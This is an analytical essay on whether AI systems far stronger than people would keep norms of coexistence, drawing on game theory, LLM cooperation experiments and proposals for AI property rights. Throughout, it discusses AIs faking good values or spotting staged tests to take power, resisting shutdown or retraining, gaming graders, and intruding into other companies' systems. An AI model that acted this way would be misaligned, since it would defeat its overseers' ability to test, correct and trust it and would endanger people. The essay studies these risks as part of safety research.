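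Hume's example doesn't show that restraint requires equal power, though, because his creatures are incapable of all resistance. People who could still do an AI serious damage would not be in those creatures' position, even if they were sure to lose a war. In the numerical example, an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning would keep the peace if its losses from war would exceed 60 and it expected people to fight. But people who expect to lose may prefer to surrender, so the AI might not believe they would fight.

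One objection is that people also follow rules protecting those who can't retaliate. Many countries punish cruelty to animals, and newborn babies have property rights. This counts against Hume's view of what justice is, but it is weaker evidence about how a lone power would behave, because other people enforce these rules and no one has ever observed a being without peers.

### Gauthier and the value of being seen through

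The philosopher David Gauthier built a moral theory on similar foundations. He argued that morality consists of the constraints self-interested agents would rationally agree to, because everyone who accepts them does better. His agents practice constrained maximization, which means they cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return and defect against everyone else.

Being trustworthy can be worthwhile even in a single meeting if others can partly see what kind of agent they are dealing with. Suppose a cheat meets a constrained maximizer who sees through the cheat with probability q. The cheat gets 1 if detected and 5 if not, for an average of 5 − 4q. Two constrained maximizers who recognize each other get 3 each, so being trustworthy is at least as good as cheating when q is 0.5 or more. The threshold is the same as for w in the repeated game because being detected now has the same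 effect on a cheat's payoff as being punished later.

Transparency could therefore partly replace repetition. Two AIs able to read each other's code might trust each other at their first meeting. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that work roughly this way, examining the other player's program before choosing. One version cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. However, for players who merely show their intentions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of why anyone should expect them to follow through once they could gain by not doing so. So the cooperation has to be built into the agent so firmly that it can't reconsider.

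Gauthier argues that agents accept constraints to gain the benefits of cooperation. By this argument, a rising AI has a reason to become trustworthy while it still needs partners, but a lone power that can take everything it wants has no such reason. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual advantage leaves out animals and others who have nothing to offer. If an AI no longer needed people, they could fall into that group.

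### Strategy or value?

These arguments all concern strategic restraint, or behaving well to get better treatment or avoid retaliation. Restraint can also come from an agent's values, because it cares about others or treats some actions as forbidden. Tipping illustrates the difference. Customers tend to tip better in restaurants near home than in distant ones, which looks strategic, but many still tip in places they will never visit again.

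By definition, a lone power has no strategic reason for restraint, unless it is mistaken about being alone. It could still value restraint for its own sake. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, even a vastly superhuman AI could aim to leave people free. The argument that FOOM leaves no time for ethics starts from the premise that coexistence norms arise from repeated interaction. That premise is true of strategic restraint but unproven for values, which an AI might acquire in training, for example, before it had dealt with any equal.

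A value also has to be strong enough. Suppose the AI in the example gives people's welfare half the weight of its own. Peace is then worth 30 + 15 = 45 to it, while taking over without a fight is still worth 100, so it takes over despite caring about people quite a lot. To choose peace, it would have to give their welfare more than 2.3 times the weight of its own.

Restraint would be much easier if the AI had modest aims, or if it treated seizing power as forbidden whatever the gain. If nothing beyond 40 made any difference to it, giving people's welfare just over a third of the weight of its own would be enough for it to keep the peace. If it treated seizing power as forbidden, the size of the prize would be irrelevant. Such a rule protects people's freedom as well as their comfort, so it is closer to Hume's justice than to his humanity.

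Strategic restraint and restraint as a value look the same while an AI is weak. Both kinds of AI keep the peace at 40 percent, and they differ only at 90 percent, when it is too late to correct a mistake. Years of good behavior during a slow takeoff would therefore be weak evidence of what an AI would do afterwards. Tests in which the AI believes it could get away with taking power would be much more useful, if people could make them convincing.

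Strategic restraint can also turn into restraint that comes from an AI's own values. The surest way for a rising AI to be trusted may be to change itself so that it really does value the peace, and to let others check the change. It would make the change for strategic reasons, but the new value would no longer depend on them. If agents try to preserve their current goals, an AI that valued the peace would have a reason to keep valuing it. For the same reason, an AI with other goals might resist the change or only pretend to make it.

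### Might even a lone AI expect to meet equals?

An AI that ruled the Earth could still be unsure whether it was alone. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of superintelligences built by other civilizations, gods, or whoever is running our world as a computer simulation. He gives several independent reasons, one of which is that if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.

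Members of the host might follow common norms, either because they deal with one another directly or because each can predict how the others would respond. Bostrom thinks a new superintelligence would have prudential reasons to respect these norms, since its interests could depend on how the host treats it. It might also have moral reasons, as a guest has reason to follow the rules of the house.

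In the numerical example, suppose the AI can take over without a fight, but a stronger observer, if there is one, will take away everything it has gained. Restraint is then the better choice if the AI thinks the chance of an observer is at least 70 percent. If the observer would also impose a loss of 200, a chance of about 23 percent is enough. With a w of 0.9, an encounter fifty rounds away counts for only half a percent as much as one today, so the argument works best on an AI that plans very far ahead.

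These calculations assume that the observer objects to takeovers, and nobody knows what a cosmic host would want. Bostrom mentions that its norms might give more votes to more powerful civilizations. He also points out that if most of its members were AIs that had escaped their makers' intentions and shared the same goal, they might welcome another one. By the folk theorem, even a long-established order among equals could treat weaker beings badly.

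*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Bostrom himself acknowledges that our region of the universe may be one that no member of the host can reach. He also acknowledges that some of the prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, so a better-informed civilization might no longer have them, and that the moral reasons affect only an AI that already has moral motives.

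Overseers who test an AI are a more familiar kind of hidden equal. A company can stage opportunities to seize power and watch what its model does. If nine out of ten of these are fake and the AI can't tell which, a purely strategic AI does better by holding back, as long as it would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. But an AI much cleverer than its testers might learn to spot the fakes, or wait for an opportunity that no tester could realistically stage.

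An AI that believes the world is a simulation may behave well because it thinks someone is judging it, but the belief can also make it less careful if it thinks its victims aren't real. Claude, for example, broke into other organizations' real systems after being told that it was in a simulation.

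## Can AI systems acquire norms of coexistence in time?

AIs might acquire norms of coexistence in time even if takeoff is sudden. They might develop norms among themselves very quickly, or they might absorb suitable values from human writing and training before takeoff begins.

### How quickly do AIs agree on a convention?

A convention is an arbitrary rule that people follow because others do, such as driving on the right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models develop conventions by themselves. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five games, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

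At first the agents mostly failed to match. Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points a game. But with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. The fourth, Llama-2-70b-Chat, was the least advanced and took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in about as many rounds.

Fifteen rounds among 24 agents add up to a few hundred games. Even if the games ran one after another and each took a minute, they would finish within a day. A four-week takeoff therefore leaves AIs plenty of time to develop conventions with one another.

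However, this is the easiest kind of norm to establish, because nobody loses by agreeing. Once everyone uses the same letter, an agent that picks another is 150 points worse off. A norm of restraint is harder to establish, because a strong agent has to give up something it could take. The experiment shows how fast AIs can coordinate, but it doesn't show that they would follow a norm of that kind.

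The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, given only the letters Q and M, at first chose each about half the time. By the third game, they were reacting to their experiences in ways that favored M. A developer who tested a single copy with no memory would have found no preference, so tests of one AI may not predict which rules a group will adopt.

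Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent with Llama-2-70b-Chat. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. People might use this effect to spread a norm that protects them, by adding agents that always follow it. Someone malicious could use the same effect to remove such a norm.

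### Do AIs cooperate when it costs them something?

Cooperation is harder to establish in games like the prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games of a fixed length against one another and against simple human-like strategies. The models scored well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving and defected for the rest of the game if the other player defected once. In a game where the two players preferred different outcomes, it failed to take turns.

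Taking turns is closer to what coexistence requires than agreeing on a letter is, because each side must sometimes accept the worse outcome. An unforgiving player is also a poor partner where accidents happen, since one mistake ends cooperation for good.

Some later models did better. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated increasingly over the rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, while other models fluctuated. It also found that, in some pairings, GPT-4o cooperated more when the game was in French than when it was in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. A person's willingness to cooperate might also depend on language, but the finding still casts some doubt on the hope that a model has one stable set of values.

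Another experiment, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), had models play the users, developers and regulators of AI. In single games where users could make their trust conditional, Mistral Large agents mostly distrusted and defected, but over ten repeated rounds they leaned toward cooperation. GPT-4o behaved differently under the same rules, and the paper suggests that Mistral Large's training may have biased it toward cooperating.

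Larger groups face free-riding. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each. Whatever they put into a common pool is doubled and returned to them in equal shares. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20. If one player keeps all 10 tokens while the others contribute theirs, that player ends up with 25 and the others with 15. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, tend to free-ride in such games, while some models without reasoning training keep contributing.

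That result is worrying because a takeoff would improve reasoning. But it doesn't prove that smarter models care less about others. A model may treat the tokens as a score to maximize, as people do when they bluff at poker, and act differently when someone would be hurt.

More recent models have not settled on cooperation either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared several companies' models across generations and found that they had become similar in how rationally they compete but still differed in how they cooperate. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes let groups of agents pass strategies from one generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up cooperating much more than groups of GPT-4o agents.

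When two models play the same game for the same number of rounds and only one learns to cooperate, the difference must predate the game and come mostly from training. Repeated interaction can bring out a disposition to cooperate within about ten rounds, but a model seems to need that disposition before the first round.

### Would norms among AIs protect people?

A norm can help a group cooperate and still harm outsiders. Companies that fix prices cooperate with one another at their customers' expense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July agreed on rules for sharing equipment while breaking into another company's systems. The letter game had no outsiders, so its conventions could neither protect nor harm them.

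The nearest evidence is about how AIs treat other AIs. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed five models in seven settings where they could help or harm another model. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration. It was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to add protections such as a way to leave a conversation.

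But Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model family better than other models. Opus 4.8 also showed more consideration when it had less to lose by helping. People don't belong to any model family, and in a takeover, an AI could lose a great deal by leaving them their land and power stations. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only apparent concern, since a model might help for other reasons. They add that concern for fellow AIs could make misaligned agents more likely to work together.

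AIs could form norms among themselves in time, but those norms might leave people out. People would benefit only if they belonged to the group or if the AIs already cared about outsiders.

### What AIs learn before a takeoff

If AIs already have suitable values, they don't need to develop any during the takeoff. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including laws, novels and arguments about right and wrong. Developers then train them further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. People worked out these norms over thousands of years of dealing with one another, but a model can learn them in months. Children similarly learn to keep promises without repeating the history that made promises useful.

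The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave some evidence for this view in a talk. He suggests that AIs may have "a lot more humanness" from the start because of what they are made from (Carlsmith 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*). Researchers looking inside models find some features that resemble human concepts. Turning models into reasonable assistants has also not been that hard, although their good behavior carries over imperfectly to new situations.

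An AI might not need human values in every respect to be safe. It could have very strange tastes in poetry, for example, and still reliably leave people in control. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". The situations that matter most are those in which the AI has a real chance to take power.

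An AI that has absorbed human ethics may still apply some parts of it and not others. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked several models about the long-term future. They generally preferred a world with several powers to one ruled by a single AI, and they rejected bargains with rogue AIs. But they were fairly comfortable with digital minds replacing biological humans, sometimes even without people's consent. They also generally accepted people giving up control over decisions for large enough gains in welfare.

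Those answers resemble Hume's humanity more than his justice, because they seemed to allow trading people's freedom for their welfare. The evaluation was small, though. Gundlach spent about two weeks on it, designed it to cost less than $20 to run and had AI write the code. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from how it would act.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on "nice" AIs

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed how much we can learn about much stronger models from the behavior of today's. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat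 people once the AIs far surpassed them in numbers and ability, and about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, though he does not expect everyone to be dead by then.

Erdil had set out his side of the argument a year earlier in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they ended up liking ice cream, so developers should not expect an AI to want what they trained it to want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject the comparison. Evolution can act on a brain only through genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its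 life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it can shape behavior much more precisely.

They instead compare training to upbringing, and write that "you do get what you train for." For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated at programming, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that the known faults of AI models, including these, are human ones, that most models rarely behave this way, and that developers have made models much easier to control by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

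This is a good reply to the claim that AIs must have alien minds, but human-like faults are not very reassuring in a system with total power. The Europeans Hume described abandoned restraint toward peoples they thought could not resist, and many tyrants had an ordinary moral education.

The principle that you get what you train for also applies to bad behavior. Developers train models to be decent, but they also reward them for passing automatic checks, which models sometimes do by cheating. If training shapes motives as precisely as Barnett and colleagues think, it should produce both decency and a willingness to cheat. Current models look like that, since they are considerate in most conversations, and some cheat when a task is very hard.

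*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo's group, describes how this mixture could go wrong. Developers give each model a written set of principles, but perfect honesty does not earn the highest scores in training. The later models therefore learn goals that differ from the principles, and the strongest of them works against its makers. A fictional scenario can't show how likely this is, but this one could happen even if the AI didn't start with alien motives, as long as training for success gradually outweighed training for decency.

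A sudden takeoff also poses a problem for Erdil's side. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep correcting AIs while they are strong enough to resist control in some situations but not in others. They compare AIs at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can just switch off but which can't take over the world. They explicitly exclude AI that goes instantly from weak to all-powerful. In a four-week takeoff, this intermediate stage might last a few days, so people would have to rely mostly on values the AI already had.

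### Do good values survive gains in ability?

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano mainly warned about training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano opened the lectures by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years. The worry is that models are learning to game their grading, according to *'Sock puppets'*, a report in Forbes Australia.

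In his interview with Patel the same month, Christiano said that fixing these flaws and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach was more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Even if no single approach is more likely than not to work, a combination might be. If three independent approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent. If all three relied on the same assumption, for instance that people can recognize a bad answer, they would tend to fail together, and the combined chance could be close to 40 percent.

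Relying on AIs for the solution also means trusting them before the problem is solved, though not completely. An AI could be honest enough to help design the next model safely without being trustworthy enough to rule the world. In Carlsmith's plan, each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. But a model that cheated on this work could pass its faults on to every later generation.

Some evidence suggests that training an AI to be more capable can accidentally weaken its good behavior. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether recursive self-improvement is safe. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he cites an experiment by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach on models that had received extra reasoning training in mathematics or programming. The training contained nothing harmful, but afterwards many of the models reasoned their way out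 of following their safety rules. When asked how to steal credit card data, for example, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing defenses, although the user had not said so.

Yong and Bach also found that the models kept their safety behavior if their training included a small amount of safety material. So developers can avoid the damage when they know to look for it. In a takeoff driven by AI, the AI doing the research would have to notice the damage and want to prevent it.

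An AI's values could also last and still fail to protect people. Conitzer imagines humans aligned with ants. They fight off anteaters with great devotion, but when the ants start dying of an unknown cause, the humans carry on with their usual tasks without much concern. They still hold the value they learned, but it covers only familiar dangers.

In another example, which bears on freedom, he says that someone who wants to respect a dog's wishes can ask whether it would rather have dinner or go for a walk, but not whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. A superintelligence that sincerely wanted people's consent might have the same difficulty. It could protect an area of life in which people decide for themselves, but it would have to decide the limits of that area.

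### Can tests reveal what an AI values?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendliness weak evidence, because developers kept training it until it was friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anyone's friendliness. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but this isn't worth believing without specific evidence.

The strength of this reply depends on how good an AI is at pretending. Suppose you think at first that a model is equally likely to have good values or to be faking them. If a faker would slip up in 1 percent of tests, 500 clean results reduce the chance that the model is faking to less than 1 percent. If a faker would slip up only once in 100,000 tests, the same results leave that chance at almost 50 percent.

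Current models probably resemble the clumsier faker. They fail often enough, and write down enough of their reasoning, that people would probably have discovered a hidden plan shared by millions of copies. So Erdil is right that their behavior is evidence about them, but behavioral tests become less informative as models improve.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

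Tests can also show that an AI has a value but not how well that value will hold up against its other goals. Many of the July agents evidently knew the norm against breaking into other companies' systems, but passing their own test mattered more to them.

### How long do the values have to last?

Language models know a great deal of human ethics before any takeoff begins, and AI agents can settle on a convention in an afternoon, so the claim that ethics has no time to form is wrong about language models. It is much less certain whether the models' values are strong enough to restrain them or would last through a takeoff.

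Suppose an AI has a value that would protect people, and each new generation has a fixed, independent chance of keeping it.

| Chance that one generation keeps the value | Chance that it survives 10 generations | Chance that it survives 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real generations of AI would not be independent. An AI that tries to preserve its values, and knows how, would be more likely to pass them on, but it would pass on a subtly wrong value just as carefully.

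People can also improve the odds by checking each generation before it builds the next. If a generation has a 90 percent chance of keeping the value, and people catch and repair nine out of ten failures, that chance rises to 99 percent. Over ten generations, the chance that the value survives goes from 35 to 90 percent.

Those checks take time. If ten generations fit into four weeks, people have less than three days to check each one, compared with about ten weeks if the generations are spread over two years. OpenAI took 68 days to uncover its agents' activity, which would just about fit into the slower schedule. A sudden takeoff is still dangerous for an AI's ethics, because people would have too little time to find out whether the values they had trained into it were still there.

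## Would a slower takeoff with many AIs lead to coexistence with humans?

If AI improves over many years and no project gets far ahead, people have time to check what they have built. Some writers think people could then live safely even alongside AIs that don't share their values, because the AIs would do better by obeying the law and trading than by fighting. But people may not gain enough from trade to live on, and AIs might uphold laws among themselves without extending legal protection to people.

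### Hanson's case for law

In 2009, Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop he attended mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson disagreed with both groups. He argued that people who have to move abroad want a country where they can prosper without fearing for their lives or property, and don't choose one by how its residents answer a survey of values.

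Hanson wanted robots to be as capable as possible and to live with people under a law both accepted. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, it matters little what they want. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell, and Hanson compared their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. People would live off their property, which might buy a comfortable life in such a rich world. He thought this could last if robots used the same law among themselves as with people.

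In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save and pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts because doing so might undermine all the other contracts their society relied on. He accepted that this might not always work, but thought it much easier than proving that an AI and all its successors would have good values forever.

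*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would in principle be far better than one that only traded with them. Few would disagree, so Hanson's proposal is most useful if nobody can reliably give AIs such values.

### Would free AIs have less reason to deceive people?

Matthew Barnett, Erdil's co-author, expects the first AIs with independent goals to be too weak to take over the world. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he argues that such AIs have good reason to hide their goals or escape, since people can shut them down or modify them at any time. If they could own property and make contracts, they could pursue their goals openly.

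An AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to steal, because people may switch it off if it does, and then it gets no more paperclips. If it can earn money, it can buy them instead. Barnett thinks the same is true of most goals, though an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would be an exception.

A commenter objected that legal rights only change which rules an AI would gain by breaking. Suppose an AI could double its wealth if the people on the other side of a contract got sick and died. It could secretly release a virus, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would then be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth. An AI that maximizes expected wealth will release the virus whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent.

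Barnett cited Fearon's argument that rational opponents usually have a bargain available that both prefer to fighting. The commenter pointed out that the bargain here would be extortion. People would pay the AI not to release the virus, and another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. So Barnett's proposal still needs police who can catch a very clever criminal.

### Why people and AIs might attack each other

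In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out a similar proposal in more detail. They consider AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating people but could lose a lot by trying.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and the police and courts would support the company. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down or retrains it, so it has reason to resist. A limited attack would provoke retaliation, so each side has reason to disable the other permanently.

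Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,500, both sides would prefer peace as long as each trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

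Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but people would be tempted to withdraw it later, and for some payoffs it can't work. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. People must leave the AI more than 1,000 for it to prefer working for them to fighting, and they must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so 3,999 can't cover both.

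### How small trades could keep the peace

No court could enforce a contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other, because the winner could destroy the court too. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as a company giving an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. Both sides gain if each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an honest trade is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the other side gets nothing. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves each side with 2, so honesty is the better choice. AIs would also need the right to own property, since otherwise people could confiscate their earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged them, since otherwise anyone could threaten them into a bad deal.

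Each side earns only 3 per trade, compared with 5,000 from a decisive war, but trade can continue indefinitely while such a war happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would rather keep trading than attack.

This conclusion depends on how much the parties care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their model and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 an attack is worth. For trade to match the attack, each trade has to count for at least 99.94 percent as much as the one before. That means the parties can discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year if they trade once a day, but only about 3 percent if they trade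 once a week.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses its earlier profits from trade. If a real AI could keep them, it would weigh an attack only against the profits from future trades, however many trades it had already made.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it is sure enough that the other is about to. If future trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that people will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while people could still force AIs to work for nothing. People would be giving up free labor, so this would be a more convincing sign of goodwill than a promise.

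Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies looked only at humans, so they are a better guide to AIs of roughly human ability than to much stronger ones.

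### What if the AIs keep getting stronger?

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal can't restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They also concede that rights could help an AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. War would then come later, when people had no chance of winning.

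To prevent this, people would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The law would punish attempts to gain power much more severely than the immediate harm seemed to justify. People could also prepare defenses, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. The loss would hurt AIs more than people, who can do most things with ordinary computers.

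These rules would also have to bind companies, because a ban on self-improvement achieves little if the company that made the AI, or a rival in another country, can keep improving it.

If both sides can see roughly when the AI will no longer need people, each may want to strike before then. Daniel Filan raised this problem in *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 podcast interview. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about it and that his proposal does not solve AI risk. He agreed that a war everyone expects soon would start immediately. But if the war might be two million years away, or might never come, both sides could treat trade as having no end.

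Salib also thought that early trade could help people influence what happens later. For example, AIs might get and keep their rights only if they accept rules that slow AI progress. An AI might agree because it prefers a fairly safe income to a gamble on war. This is a good reason to start trading early, but the arrangement works only while losing those rights would hurt the AI more than a war would.

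The proposal would also disrupt the AI business, because an AI with these rights could refuse to work for the company that made it. Filan doubted that companies would spend much on building such AIs. Salib suggested that an AI could owe its makers perhaps 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a fixed maximum return.

### Could people live on what AIs would pay them?

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might hire people even if AIs were better at every job. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do them in an hour. Betty is slower, but she has a comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less to do the job than Alice would.

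Comparative advantage ensures gains from trade, but not a living wage. Suppose an AI's robot can clean a server room in one minute, and could earn $10 in that minute doing something else. A person needs a whole day to clean the room, so the AI will pay at most $10 a day. Suppose also that the land needed to grow this person's food would earn the AI $40 a day as a solar farm for its computers. The landowner can charge the AI up to $40 a day, so the food will cost about $40 a day too. The AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below $10 a day, but the person can't afford food on that wage.

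| Per day | At first | If the AI's other work becomes ten times as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| The most the AI will pay the worker | $10 | $100 |
| What the worker's food land would earn as a solar farm | $40 | $400 |
| The worker's shortfall | At least $30 | At least $300 |

A more capable AI may therefore pay more and still leave the worker worse off. Better farming could prevent this. If a tenth of the land could feed the worker, the rent in the first case would be only $4 a day, which a wage of $10 might cover.

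The same example shows why gains from trade may not prevent theft. If the AI pays the worker $5 a day, it profits by $5. If the worker owns the land and the AI can seize it at no cost, the AI makes $40 by doing so.

Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". If it were short of chips instead, it would have reason to hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live. They also suggest that a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by developing nuclear fusion. But in their own example, the AI's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, so it would keep building computers, which would need more energy and land.

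In the interview, Salib agreed that wages could fall below what people need to survive, and said researchers should find out when this is likely. Filan added that an AI might not hire people if explaining a job to them took more effort than doing the job itself.

The worker in the example would be safe if they owned the land and the AI respected their ownership. They could grow food on it or rent it out for $40 a day. In the long run, people's survival may therefore depend more on property than on jobs, as Hanson's comparison with retirement implies. People without property would need a share of the income from property that others own, for example through taxes.

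### Would robbing people endanger the AIs' own property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs might respect people's property even when human labor is worthless. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to seize that wealth, and they would easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would suffer. If AIs owned property too, each would have reason to worry that if people's property were seized, its own might be next.

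*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how coexistence could work among agents that don't care about one another. Everyone commits to defending whoever is under attack, so anyone who tries to rob a weak agent has to fight the strong ones too. To rob people safely, an AI would have to win over most of the powerful AIs before any of them reported it. People could be almost powerless and still be safe, as long as there were many powerful AIs and no small group of them could overpower the rest.

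People might be safer if they owned little, because AIs would gain less by robbing them. If people owned half the world's wealth, the AIs could double their own by taking it, which might be worth almost a 50 percent risk of losing everything later. If people owned only 1 percent, taking it would not be worth raising that risk by more than 1 percentage point.

But *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that AIs could treat the line between AIs and humans as a natural stopping point, and so still trust one another after robbing people. The essay therefore recommends putting people and AIs under the same laws. It also favors a wide variety of AIs and mixtures of human and machine, so that there is no clear line to draw.

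Assadi says his argument fails if one AI becomes so strong that it needs nobody else, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights, or if they agree on property rights for AIs only. He gives a software intelligence explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

He also doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly. They could show each other their weights, but nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its weights. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a flaw in it. He expects AIs to work alongside people in many different organizations, so "AIs against humans" is not an obvious division on which to base an agreement that excludes people. Denying AIs rights could make it one, much as slavery gave slaves a common enemy.

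The historical evidence for his argument is mixed. Assadi notes that even the Mongols and the Spanish conquerors did not take everything from the peoples they defeated. He considers Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the islanders and removed the rest, the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. He argues that the United States made a mistake in driving out the Cherokees, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its promises. Yet white Americans' property stayed fairly secure. A society can evidently rob a clearly marked group of outsiders and still keep its rules among insiders, and AIs might do the same to humans.

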